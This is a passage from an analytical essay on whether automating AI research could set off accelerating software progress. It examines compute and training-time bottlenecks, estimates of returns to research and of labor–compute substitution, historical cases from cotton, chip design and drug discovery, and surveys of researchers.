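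Software progress then speeds up immediately. In a simple version of the model, 30 times as many researchers make progress only 2.8 times faster because they get in each other's way. Thinking 30 times faster multiplies the pace by another 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15. After comparing this with surveys and other methods, Davidson and Houlden settle on a median speedup of 8, with a range of 2 to 32.

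What happens next depends on r. Davidson and Houlden include the labor share in r, so their threshold is 1, and dividing by the labor share again would count it twice. They start with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because more efficient training produces more capable models as well as more copies, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, to account for software approaching its limits.

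The cut from 4 to 3 is smaller than the halving of r that their labor share of one-half would produce by itself. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the main training run. More chips never let researchers run many more of these experiments, because the main run grew too, so fixing the number of chips takes away less than it seems to. If φ was large in the past, the end of hardware growth is therefore less harmful, but the same φ would keep software progress from loosening the constraint later. The adjustment for fixed hardware scale makes up most of the difference, and the two cuts together reduce r by more than half. Eth and Davidson also adjust for fixed hardware, lowering their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2, and this range should also be compared with 1.

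With every input at its median, feedback adds little speed. r falls as software improves and drops below 1 after about seven doublings, when progress is only about 15% faster than it was just after the eightfold jump, so the feedback does more to sustain the early pace than to raise it. Dramatic outcomes come from combinations with a high r, a large initial jump or distant limits. Over the whole range of inputs, Davidson and Houlden find a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

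### Spending gains on faster training

Training takes time even when AI does all the research, but a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten it. In Eth and Davidson's example, a laboratory with a 30-fold gain could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time.

In the six-month example, suppose each old model brought one doubling of efficiency and each new one brings 4.6 doublings. The laboratory can use one of those doublings to cut training from two months to one, leaving 3.6 for a better model. Progress per month is slightly lower in that generation. In the next generation, if ideas are no harder to find, the laboratory gets all 4.6 doublings in five months instead of six, and progress per month is 20% faster than if it had never made the trade.

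Repeating the trade can keep training time from setting a minimum cycle length. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, any number fits into eight months. Each cut still uses up efficiency that could have gone into a better model, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it may not be possible to both keep r above 1 and shorten every run.

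Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. If software would otherwise have to double five times for the pace of progress to double, with retraining it has to double six times, because one doubling is used to halve the training time. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling would have been enough, two are needed. When Davidson and Houlden added the same rule to their model, their probabilities changed by at most two percentage points.

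The delay is longer if full automation comes suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, the simulated software level reaches infinity five months after automation without retraining. With retraining, this takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days.

These calculations assume that a company can always turn an efficiency gain into a shorter run by using its chips in parallel, and that further gains remain available. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level software that already gets half of a chip's possible performance. Improving that software can at most double the speed, and after that progress has to come from somewhere else.

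### Judgment, review, chips and data

Unlike training time, research judgment can improve with a better model and no change to the hardware. The new model can start choosing experiments on the day it is ready, although a model that is more capable overall may not have better judgment.

Human review can become a tighter bottleneck as AI gets better, because more results arrive and the systems that people have to check become harder to understand. Faster work elsewhere frees people to help with review. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI did 95% of research tasks, the people moved to the remaining 5% could give those tasks 20 times as much effort. But the amount of review required is partly a choice, and a company or government may want more of it as models become more powerful. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand new developments, check their safety or assess legal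 risk.

Better AI can help provide more chips, which would relieve several constraints at once. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, treat software, chip design and chip production as separate feedback loops. They guess that the software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip design loop 65% and the chip production loop 80%. The loops' values of r add up, so several loops that couldn't sustain acceleration individually might do so together.

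The loops with better odds are also slower, since factories, power plants and robots take time to build. Revenue is another route, because better models earn more and companies already spend that money on chips, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy that automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Growth in the simulation became explosive within six years, and bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough.

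Real-world data is slow to collect when the outcome takes a long time, as with a drug trial or a year of running a business. Forethought considers the worry that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which might take years or decades to gather, but doubts that this would stop progress from accelerating. A shortage of real-world data may also matter less for AI research than for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which models keep improving at designing algorithms, where software can check the results, while their usefulness for other work grows much more slowly.

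| Constraint | How a better model could widen it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Make tests cheaper to run, or predict large results from smaller tests | Within a generation if γ exceeds φ; otherwise not at all |
| Training time | Provide efficiency gains that the laboratory can spend on a shorter run | From the next training run, at some cost in capability |
| Research judgment | Choose experiments better and stop the hopeless ones early | As soon as the model is in use, if it has improved at this |
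| Human review | Do routine checks, explain results and free staff to review them | Partly at once; the rest depends on how much review people require |
| Chips and power | Get more out of existing chips, earn money for new ones and help design better ones | Existing chips within a generation; purchases in months or years; new factories and power plants in years |
| Real-world data | Learn from fewer examples, and generate practice problems | Within a generation where software can check the answers; years where outcomes take years to appear |

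## The historical record: bottlenecks that moved and bottlenecks that stayed

In theory, a better model loosens the constraint on its successor only if it improves the efficiency of experiments faster than it increases their size. AI research has had capable AI tools for only a few years, so it is hard to tell from that field whether this happens in practice. Older industries have longer records of what happened after one step of the work became much faster.

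### Cotton

The usual story about cotton begins with the flying shuttle, which John Kay invented in the 1730s. Weavers had thrown the shuttle across the loom by hand. With Kay's device they pulled a string instead, and could make nearly twice as much cloth. Spinners still made one thread at a time, so weavers ran short of yarn, and the shortage led to machines that spun many threads at once.

The yarn shortage was real, but growing demand for cloth probably did more to cause it than the flying shuttle did. *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning, 1835*, an extract from an early history of the industry, repeats a report that weavers often walked three or four miles in a morning and called on five or six spinners to get enough yarn for the rest of the day. Baines notes that cotton weavers made little use of the flying shuttle until 1760, and James Hargreaves, a weaver who lived near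 Blackburn, was probably working on the spinning jenny by 1764. That leaves the shuttle only a few years to have caused the shortage. Around Blackburn, the wool trade was also hiring spinners at attractive wages.

Need alone did not produce a solution either. Lewis Paul patented a machine that spun cotton with rollers in 1738, three decades before Richard Arkwright made the idea profitable. In between, a London society offered prizes for better textile machinery. It collected models of six new spinning wheels from the 1760s, but none succeeded.

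Hargreaves and Arkwright did succeed, and the bottleneck first moved to an earlier step in making yarn, in which workers combed the raw cotton and drew it into a loose thread. In 1755 John Holker, an inspector for the French government, reported that in Lancashire one woman prepared cotton for every three who spun it. In 1786 a Barcelona workshop with 36-spindle jennies had five people preparing cotton for every four spinning it. If preparation took as much labor per pound in both places, the jenny had cut the total labor per pound by 55%, and even instant spinning could have cut it by only 75%. Inventors then built machines for preparation too.

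By the 1780s factories were making yarn cheaply, and weaving held the industry back. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, reports that manufacturers responded by hiring more weavers, until Britain had nearly a quarter of a million of them in the 1810s. From the late 1790s, weavers earned more than building laborers, whose pay had been similar a few years earlier. Edmund Cartwright, who knew nothing about machinery, began work on a mechanical loom in 1784 and spent about £30,000 without producing a commercially viable one. The first design to reach commercial use was William Horrocks's, patented in 1803.

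Averaged over the working day, Horrocks's power loom carried the thread across the cloth 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver managed 65. In a 13-hour factory day it made about three-quarters as much cloth as the weaver made in nine and a half hours. It was still profitable because factory owners could hire women for less than hand weavers earned, and because another new machine, which stiffened the thread in advance, let one worker and an assistant run two looms. Power looms matched the hand weaver's speed only around 1820, and by 1860 they were three times as fast.

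According to Allen, cheap yarn helped bring about the power loom, but only by making it worth inventing. Cheap yarn raised weavers' pay, and so the value of the labor a loom would save, which meant inventors could make money from a slower loom that cost less to develop. Allen likewise attributes the spinning machines to spinners' high wages, but this is disputed. In *Losing the thread*, Humphries and Schneider (2020) defend their own long-run series of spinners' wages, which they see as evidence against Allen's explanation.

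A spinning machine could not help anyone design a loom. Manufacturers first eased the shortage of weaving by drawing in more weavers, and the industry later overcame it with a separate invention, the power loom. The first commercial power loom appeared about two decades after cheap yarn did, and it took almost as long again for the machine to match a hand weaver's speed.

### Computer chips

Chips are a closer match because engineers design them on computers that contain earlier chips. According to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*, engineers turned to computers once chips began to hold thousands of transistors. By 1966 James Koford and colleagues at IBM were entering circuit designs on graphical displays. Their software checked the designs for errors and converted them into the patterns needed for manufacturing.

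Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, warned that design was about to become the limit on progress, because companies would be able to manufacture chips that they could not design in time. At Intel, where Lattin worked, and elsewhere, chips had become four times as complex in two years, while design methods had stayed the same for six or seven. One person could lay out five to ten transistors a day, including checks and corrections. Even at ten a day, a chip with 100,000 transistors, which Lattin expected by 1982, would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug.

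Lattin proposed that designers draw one block of circuitry and copy it many times, which did not require faster computers. Intel's 8086 processor contained 4.4 transistors for each one that a designer had drawn. Lattin thought this ratio could rise to between 10 and 20, which would cut the layout work from 60 person-years to 5.

Intel went much further. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, describes how the company's engineers repeatedly automated whichever task had become the most laborious. For the 80286, released in 1982, they simulated the chip's logic in software but translated it into circuit drawings by hand. For the 80386, three years later, software generated much of the control circuitry and arranged it on the chip. For the 486, they set out to automate the whole path from a description of the logic to the finished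 layout. About 100 people designed the 486, which had 1.2 million transistors. At Lattin's rate of ten transistors a day, the layout alone would have taken about 700 person-years, although repetitive parts such as the built-in memory would have needed much less time per transistor.

Some of these tools worked only because computing had become cheap. To arrange the circuits of the 80386, Intel used simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly those that improve it. The method takes a lot of computation, but Intel's designers had spare time on an IBM mainframe and could keep adjusting the settings to get better layouts. Computing power thus replaced labor where labor was scarce. The mainframe did not run on Intel's previous processor, however, so the feedback went through the computer industry as a whole. Much of the gain also came from algorithms developed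 at the University of California, Berkeley, and their contribution is hard to separate from that of faster machines.

Intel benefited mainly through larger gains per generation. Its major processors still appeared three or four years apart, but each had on average about four times as many transistors as the one before. Albert Yu, who managed the microprocessor division, thought the company could keep to its schedule only by introducing new tools.

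The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was an industry-wide plan for chip technology. Its *2001 Design* (2001) estimated that a chip for a handheld organizer cost about $15 million to design, and would have cost $342 million without the advances in design technology since 1993. That is a 23-fold saving in eight years, but the exact figure deserves some suspicion, because a writer for the trade site Design & Reuse heard from several people that a well-known ITRS slide on design costs came from a single design at one company.

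Even with these savings, design fell behind manufacturing. *Designing for Success* (Spirakis, 1999) cited an industry finding that chip complexity was growing more than twice as fast as the industry's ability to build chips. ITRS likewise found that the supply of transistors was growing faster than designers' ability to use them well. By then manufacturing cycles took weeks, while design and verification took months or years. The tools had made any given chip far cheaper to design, but each new chip needed more design work than the last. The industry may have made this worse by investing much more in manufacturing technology than in design technology.

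### More researchers for each doubling

The best-known evidence against strong feedback in chips comes from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Researchers now have far better computers, but these have not made up for the growing difficulty of the work. The paper found similar declines in research productivity in other industries.

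This is weaker evidence about design tools than it seems, because density depends mostly on manufacturing. Better design software helps engineers use a million transistors but does much less to shrink them.

The finding also leaves open what would happen if the product could do the research. Over about four decades, density doubled roughly 20 times, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. That puts the returns to research, r, at nearly 5. If chips could have replaced the researchers, and each doubling of density had doubled the amount of research they could do, an r that high would have made progress accelerate dramatically, assuming labor was the only input. In fact the research workforce grew only as fast as companies hired people, and density grew at a steady exponential rate. The estimate of r is somewhat high, because it includes gains that came from giving researchers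 better computers and equipment.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* commentary on the paper objects to treating steady exponential growth as the normal case. By its count, density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added tens of millions of times as much density as the first and unsurprisingly took more people. The objection is fair if the question is whether researchers have become less productive, since each of them now adds far more transistors than before, but it does not affect r, which is calculated from doublings.

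### Drug discovery

The record in drug research is much less encouraging. In the 2012 paper *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, as Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* recounts. They named the decline Eroom's law, a reference to Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backward. A later essay by Scannell puts the total fall up to 2010 at roughly a hundredfold after inflation. Over the same period, some drug research tools improved about as fast as computer chips, and DNA sequencing improved even faster.

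This is partly because the faster tools did not speed up trials in people. A trial has to last until patients recover, relapse or develop side effects, however quickly a laboratory found the drug.

But slow trials cannot be the whole explanation. By Amdahl's law, speeding up the early steps might achieve very little, though it would not make the process less productive. For productivity to fall a hundredfold, the rest of the work must have become harder, or companies must have spent their money less efficiently.

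Scannell and colleagues suggested several possible reasons for this in their 2012 paper. One is that a new drug has to compete with a growing stock of older ones, many of them cheap and effective. This makes success less likely and trials larger, because a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an improvement half as large. Past successes therefore made the slow step slower, which is the opposite of what the argument about AI research requires. The researchers also thought that regulators tended to tighten the rules after a drug had harmed people and seldom relaxed them later, and that companies were too quick to respond to problems by adding staff and money.

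Their remaining explanation, the most relevant to AI research, is that companies put too much faith in basic science and mass screening as ways to find drugs that would work in people. If screening had selected better candidates, it could have relieved the bottleneck without shortening any trials. For example, if one candidate in five succeeded instead of one in ten, a company would pay for five sets of trials per approved drug instead of ten.

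A simple calculation shows why more screening may not achieve this. Suppose a company tests molecules in the laboratory and takes the one with the best score into trials. Scores and true effectiveness both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. If the company tests a thousand molecules, the winner will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations more effective than a typical molecule. Testing a million raises the figure to 1.9, but the company could get the same improvement without the thousandfold increase in screening by using a better test, one that raises the correlation to 0.6.

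Scannell's later work focuses on how well laboratory screens and disease models predict results. The National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp* describes this as perhaps the main bottleneck in productivity.

An AI company faces the same problem when it uses small models to choose ideas for large training runs. Even if AI lets its staff try a thousand times as many ideas, the company may gain little where small models poorly predict the results of large runs. But it can improve its predictions by comparing large runs with the small experiments that preceded them. It learns the result of a training run in weeks or months, while a drug company waits years for each result and gets far fewer chances to make such comparisons.

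### Conditions for a bottleneck to move

These industries differ mainly in whether the fast step produced something the slow step could use. Computers could do design work, so better chips directly increased the industry's capacity to design more chips. Yarn could not be used to build looms. Drug screening produced more candidates, but the trials needed better ones. By this standard, AI research should resemble chip design, because a model can write training software and analyze experiments. It will look more like drug research wherever progress depends on large runs whose results nobody can predict.

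A useful product is not enough to remove a bottleneck if the work at the slow step grows faster than the product can reduce it. This happened in chip design, where tools saved most of the cost of designing a given chip but could not keep up with the chips that manufacturing made possible. Progress continued, though designers could not make full use of the available transistors.

How long an industry can work around a bottleneck also matters. The cotton industry could wait decades for a power loom because it could hire and train many more hand weavers in the meantime. An AI company that runs short of experiment compute has no similar stopgap.

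Three cases cannot establish any of this as a general rule. Writers on the subject choose these famous examples knowing how they turned out. The conditions above come from those outcomes, so the same outcomes cannot test them. The industries also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. For example, drug companies need a regulator's approval and chip companies don't, which might explain much of the difference between them. The cases are also no guide to how often bottlenecks loosen, because an industry that stalled early would have left less of a record. To estimate that, historians would need a large sample of industries, chosen without regard to how each turned out.

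Chip design shows that a product can help relieve the bottleneck on its successors, while drug discovery shows that even a very large gain in the early steps may not speed up the whole process. But no product in the three industries could take over the job of choosing what to research next.

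## Statistical estimates: can research labor replace compute?

Better models give a company more research labor. How far that labor can make up for a shortage of chips depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute. Nobody has measured σ directly. People have tried to infer it from what companies bought and, where data are lacking, have argued from extreme cases.

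### What companies bought

The main attempt to estimate statistically whether research labor can replace compute is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In it, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

Their method assumes that companies try to get as much research as they can for their money. When one input gets cheaper, such a company uses more of it, and how much more depends on how well it replaces the other. Under the CES formula,

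log(compute / labor) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company will use six times as much compute per worker at a σ of 2.58, 1.4 times as much at a σ of 0.5, and the same amount at a σ of 0. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to the data, allowing for permanent differences between companies, and estimated a σ of 2.58, a value at which labor and compute are good substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had increased their compute per employee by proportionally more than the relative price had fallen, so wages took a shrinking share of spending on the two.

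But perhaps researchers don't need compute as such. They may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, which have grown enormously. In a second version, labor therefore works alongside a number of near-frontier experiments:

experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test with a thousandth of the main run's compute is informative enough, x is 1,000. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. A buyer who spends more on something as its price rises usually has trouble doing without it. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but zero is well within the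 margin of error and would mean that research labor and compute are strict complements.

The same purchases thus look like easy substitution if companies were buying computation, and like no substitution at all if they were buying frontier experiments. The gap remains in all of the paper's checks:

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
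| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The first column is less reliable than it looks. With the different compute prices, σ falls below 1, which would cap the gains from labor, though only at over 300 times the current pace. The estimate for 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, which is too large to tell whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements.

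### Weak points in the data

The most serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time. Based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. If the fraction changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong. A different but fixed fraction wouldn't affect the estimates, because the constant in the equation would absorb the difference.

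Under this assumption, every company in the data ran the same number of frontier experiments each year. If labor and experiments were strict complements, such a company would have had no use for more researchers. Yet by their own estimates, headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- or threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. Either the number of experiments also grew, or additional researchers were useful without more experiments, or much of the hiring was outside research. The headcounts don't separate research staff from other employees.

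The assumption also weakens the paper's main reason for doubting the raw-compute version, which is that adding training compute to the equation changes σ a great deal. If that version were right, σ should not change. But research compute in these data is just training compute divided by three, so the added variable is already part of the quantity the equation is supposed to explain. Adding it would probably have changed σ even if the raw-compute version were right.

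The raw-compute version uses only the price of computation, but better algorithms also make a given experiment cheaper. Companies were therefore responding to a larger fall in price than the one in the data, which suggests that the true σ is below 2.58.

Neither estimate is believable over a wide range of labor and compute. At a σ of 2.58, with equal weights on labor and compute, a company with no experiment compute would still make about a third of its usual progress. At a σ of 0, ten times as many researchers with the same compute would make no extra progress. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

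### What would still loosen the constraint

For larger gains per model, the choice between the two versions matters more than the exact value of σ. In the raw-compute version, more AI labor keeps speeding up research even if the company never buys another chip, and the open question is whether that labor grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

In the frontier version, better algorithms don't ease the bottleneck, because each experiment has to grow with the main model and the company can run only as many as before. Whitfill and Wu show that, with σ below 1 and a fixed number of experiments, software progress can become explosive only if it would have done so with a constant human staff. They find that condition implausible.

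They treat x as a fixed number. But suppose a better model helps researchers learn as much from a run at a ten-thousandth of full size as they used to learn from one at a thousandth. The same chips would then provide ten times as many useful experiments. So even if their more pessimistic estimate is right, larger gains per model can loosen the compute bottleneck, as long as those gains include better extrapolation from small experiments.

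### Eight times as much code

The evidence is better for a different elasticity, the one between coding and other research work. It comes from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported in June 2026. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. In a July note, Kwa used the rise to estimate researcher uplift.

Suppose that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. With a σ of 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The surprise is how little this changes with other values of σ:

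| σ between code and other work | Implied speedup of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers want little extra code and move their time elsewhere. They would produce eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a modest speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The two differences nearly offset each other, except at a σ of 0, where no coding speedup could produce an eightfold rise.

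The close agreement is partly luck. To a first approximation, σ has no effect on the uplift when code output rises about 7.4-fold (e²), and 8 is close to that. If output had risen 50-fold, the uplift would be 7.1 at a σ of 1 but only 3.7 at a σ of 0.5. The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that coding took before AI than to σ. If that share were a third instead of a half, the uplift would be 2 at a σ of 1.

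These estimates treat a line of code in 2026 as equivalent to a line in 2024. With half of the time spent on coding and a σ of 1, the uplift falls below 2 if the true increase in useful code is less than fourfold. Wordier code could account for much of the gap between that and the measured eightfold rise. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4. Kwa combined this adjustment with a model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and got an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. But Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code, so wordiness probably doesn't explain that jump.

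Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. If five of every eight lines at Anthropic were like this and a tenth as useful as ordinary code, the effective increase would be 3.5-fold and the uplift about 1.9. People may also write more code than is useful because they enjoy coding with AI. But AI probably helps with work besides coding, and if it made that work 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

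None of this measures whether labor can replace chips. Kwa's finding that σ is probably at least 0.5 applies to how researchers divide their own time, so putting it into a formula for labor and compute would be a mistake. The eightfold rise doesn't show what staff would have done with a fixed stock of chips either, since compute has been roughly tripling each year. To convert researcher uplift into the pace of research, Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, in which an uplift of 2.83 makes algorithms improve about 1.8 times as fast.

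### Arguments against a low ceiling

Because there is little data on AI companies, skeptics have borrowed estimates from the rest of the economy. One study of American manufacturing put σ between labor and capital at about 0.7, and other economic estimates run from roughly 0.45 to 0.87. If research labor and compute are weighted equally, these estimates imply that unlimited research labor would speed up software progress 2 to 100 times. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that such figures exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research.

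One reason is that most of them measure what happens within a year or so, before anyone has reorganized production around the new mix of inputs. Over longer periods, labor and capital seem to replace each other more easily. People may need decades to reorganize an industry, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks. This seems right about the planning, but a new way of doing research also has to be tested in experiments, and faster researchers don't make those experiments run faster.

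The economic estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them better or faster. Factory data contain no change like the one considered in a survey that Davidson cites, where eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

Davidson's other main argument is that research has several possible routes to progress, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. A company might extrapolate from smaller experiments, design better ones, or build software around existing models to make them more useful. A formula that treats compute as an indispensable input cannot represent a choice between these routes.

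Skeptics can reply that frontier experiments are the input that matters, and that efficiency gains don't provide more of them. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If frontier experiments were a hard limit, progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against strict complements, but it applies only to the world as a whole, since a company whose budget grew quickly may have been able to run as many frontier experiments as before.

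Davidson ends up with a σ between about 0.83 and 1, and thinks differences within that range matter little at first because the predictions diverge widely only after labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But with equal weights, a thousand times as much labor already speeds up research 32-fold at a σ of 1 and only 10-fold at 0.83. Davidson is more cautious in forecasting than the argument might suggest, giving a 10–40% chance that AI companies at some point achieve a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

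### A company with slow researchers

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three hypothetical companies that have the same total compute but different amounts of research labor. The ordinary company has 4,000 researchers and engineers, a year to work and 10 million top-end chips. The slow company has a week and 800 staff who are no better than the ordinary company's median. The automated company has 50 years and 200,000 staff, all of them world-class. The paper starts with the slow company because it is hard to picture a company with far more research labor than any today.

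Greenblatt guesses that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of the time to match everything the slow one achieved. If losing that much labor slows progress by a factor of ten, gaining even more should speed progress up by at least a factor of ten, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20. Anyone who expects automation to help much less has to explain why the returns to labor would run out at exactly the level human researchers have reached.

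A low σ would explain why losing labor slows research more than adding labor speeds it up. If each step is a fiftyfold change in labor, and labor and compute have equal weights at the ordinary company, then at a σ of 1 the slow company is about seven times slower and the automated one about seven times faster. At a σ of 0.5, the slow company is about 25 times slower, but the automated one is only about twice as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland mention a similar case, a farm where losing most of the water ruins the wheat crop but a hundred times as much water hardly helps. A strong intuition about the slow company therefore doesn't establish how much faster the automated one would be.

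They answer that nothing keeps today's laboratories near such a balance point. Research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without making either labor or compute useless. Companies balance spending on chips against spending on salaries, but they have never balanced chips against speed, because they can't buy employees who think 50 times faster. The second point is stronger, because the first depends on counting raw compute. If useful experiments needed more compute as models grew, the number a company could run changed far less than its compute did.

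They also imagine aliens with our chips but much slower minds, who could use the same reasoning to conclude that working at human speed would gain them little. However, our researchers complain about waiting for chips, a fact about our position that a general argument leaves out. The slow company's 800 employees wouldn't complain about this, because they would have a week to use up 10 million chip-years.

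### Five researchers' guesses

One of those complaints comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced every employee, while the supply of chips for experiments kept growing at its recent rate. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said experiments at the company were already waiting in a queue.

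Even so, the five people in the field expected progress to become between 2 and 20 times faster overall. If the copies amount to 900 times as much labor, and labor and compute have equal weights, the low end fits a σ of about 0.5 and the high end a σ of about 0.93. Thirty copies are probably worth less than one person working 30 times as fast, which would raise both values of σ. Their guesses therefore cover most of the disputed range of σ.

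The researchers disagreed most about whether labor could make experiments more productive. One estimated that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would raise productivity by 5%, while another estimated a factor of ten. One thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better selection could help a great deal. Another thought that good researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another concern was that testing only small models could lead a laboratory to discard a useful method. Training on human feedback, for example, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for a model the size of GPT-2.

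They also disagreed about whether the bottleneck would get worse with time. One expected the next three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster but the next ten years' worth only about three times faster, which would fit the easy savings running out. Two others gave larger speedups over longer periods. One of these two expected three years of progress to take one year, and ten years of progress to take one or two. Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks they are more representative of people who expect fast progress than of the field as a whole.

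### A surge in labor alone

Past data can help forecast the effects of small changes. If labor and compute have equal weights and the number of chips is fixed, doubling labor speeds up research by 33% at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, 41% at 1 and 47% at 2.58. The forecast therefore depends little on σ unless σ is close to zero. With a hundred times as much labor, research speeds up by factors of 2, 10 and 35 respectively, and nothing in the past data helps to choose between these forecasts.

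Compute also grew faster than research staff for most of the past decade, so the data cover a period when labor became scarcer relative to chips, whereas AI researchers would make it more abundant. The CES formula treats the two cases symmetrically and uses evidence about one to predict the other, but research may not be symmetric. A company with too few people can use its chips to run larger experiments or search automatically through many settings, but that is little evidence of what a company with too few chips could do with more people.

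It is also hard to tell what labor achieved, because labor, compute and software all grew together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that estimates from this period may overstate the returns to research once compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithm quality. If both start equal and grow tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold, and the usual accounting attributes a factor of ten to algorithms. But if training compute then stops growing, further work on algorithms does not raise capability.

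Past data could also understate what a surge in AI labor would do, because they include no researchers who think 30 times faster than people and no model that predicts the results of large experiments from small ones better than people can. The data make it unlikely that research labor and compute are strict complements, but they can't show where a ceiling would be or whether better models would raise it.

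Better evidence would have to come from changing labor and compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of each, which would be expensive, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The survey would be cheap, but managers would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 41% gain to show which value of σ is right. A trial that used AI labor instead of people could raise labor a hundredfold while keeping the number of chips fixed, and the competing values of σ predict very different results for an increase that large.

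## Controlled tests: does AI make experiments cheaper or better chosen?

Nobody has yet published a trial that raises AI labor a hundredfold while holding chips fixed, but researchers have run controlled tests of narrower questions, including whether a model can speed up training code and whether it can pick a better next step than a person. A model that did either would get more research out of the same chips.

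### Faster training code

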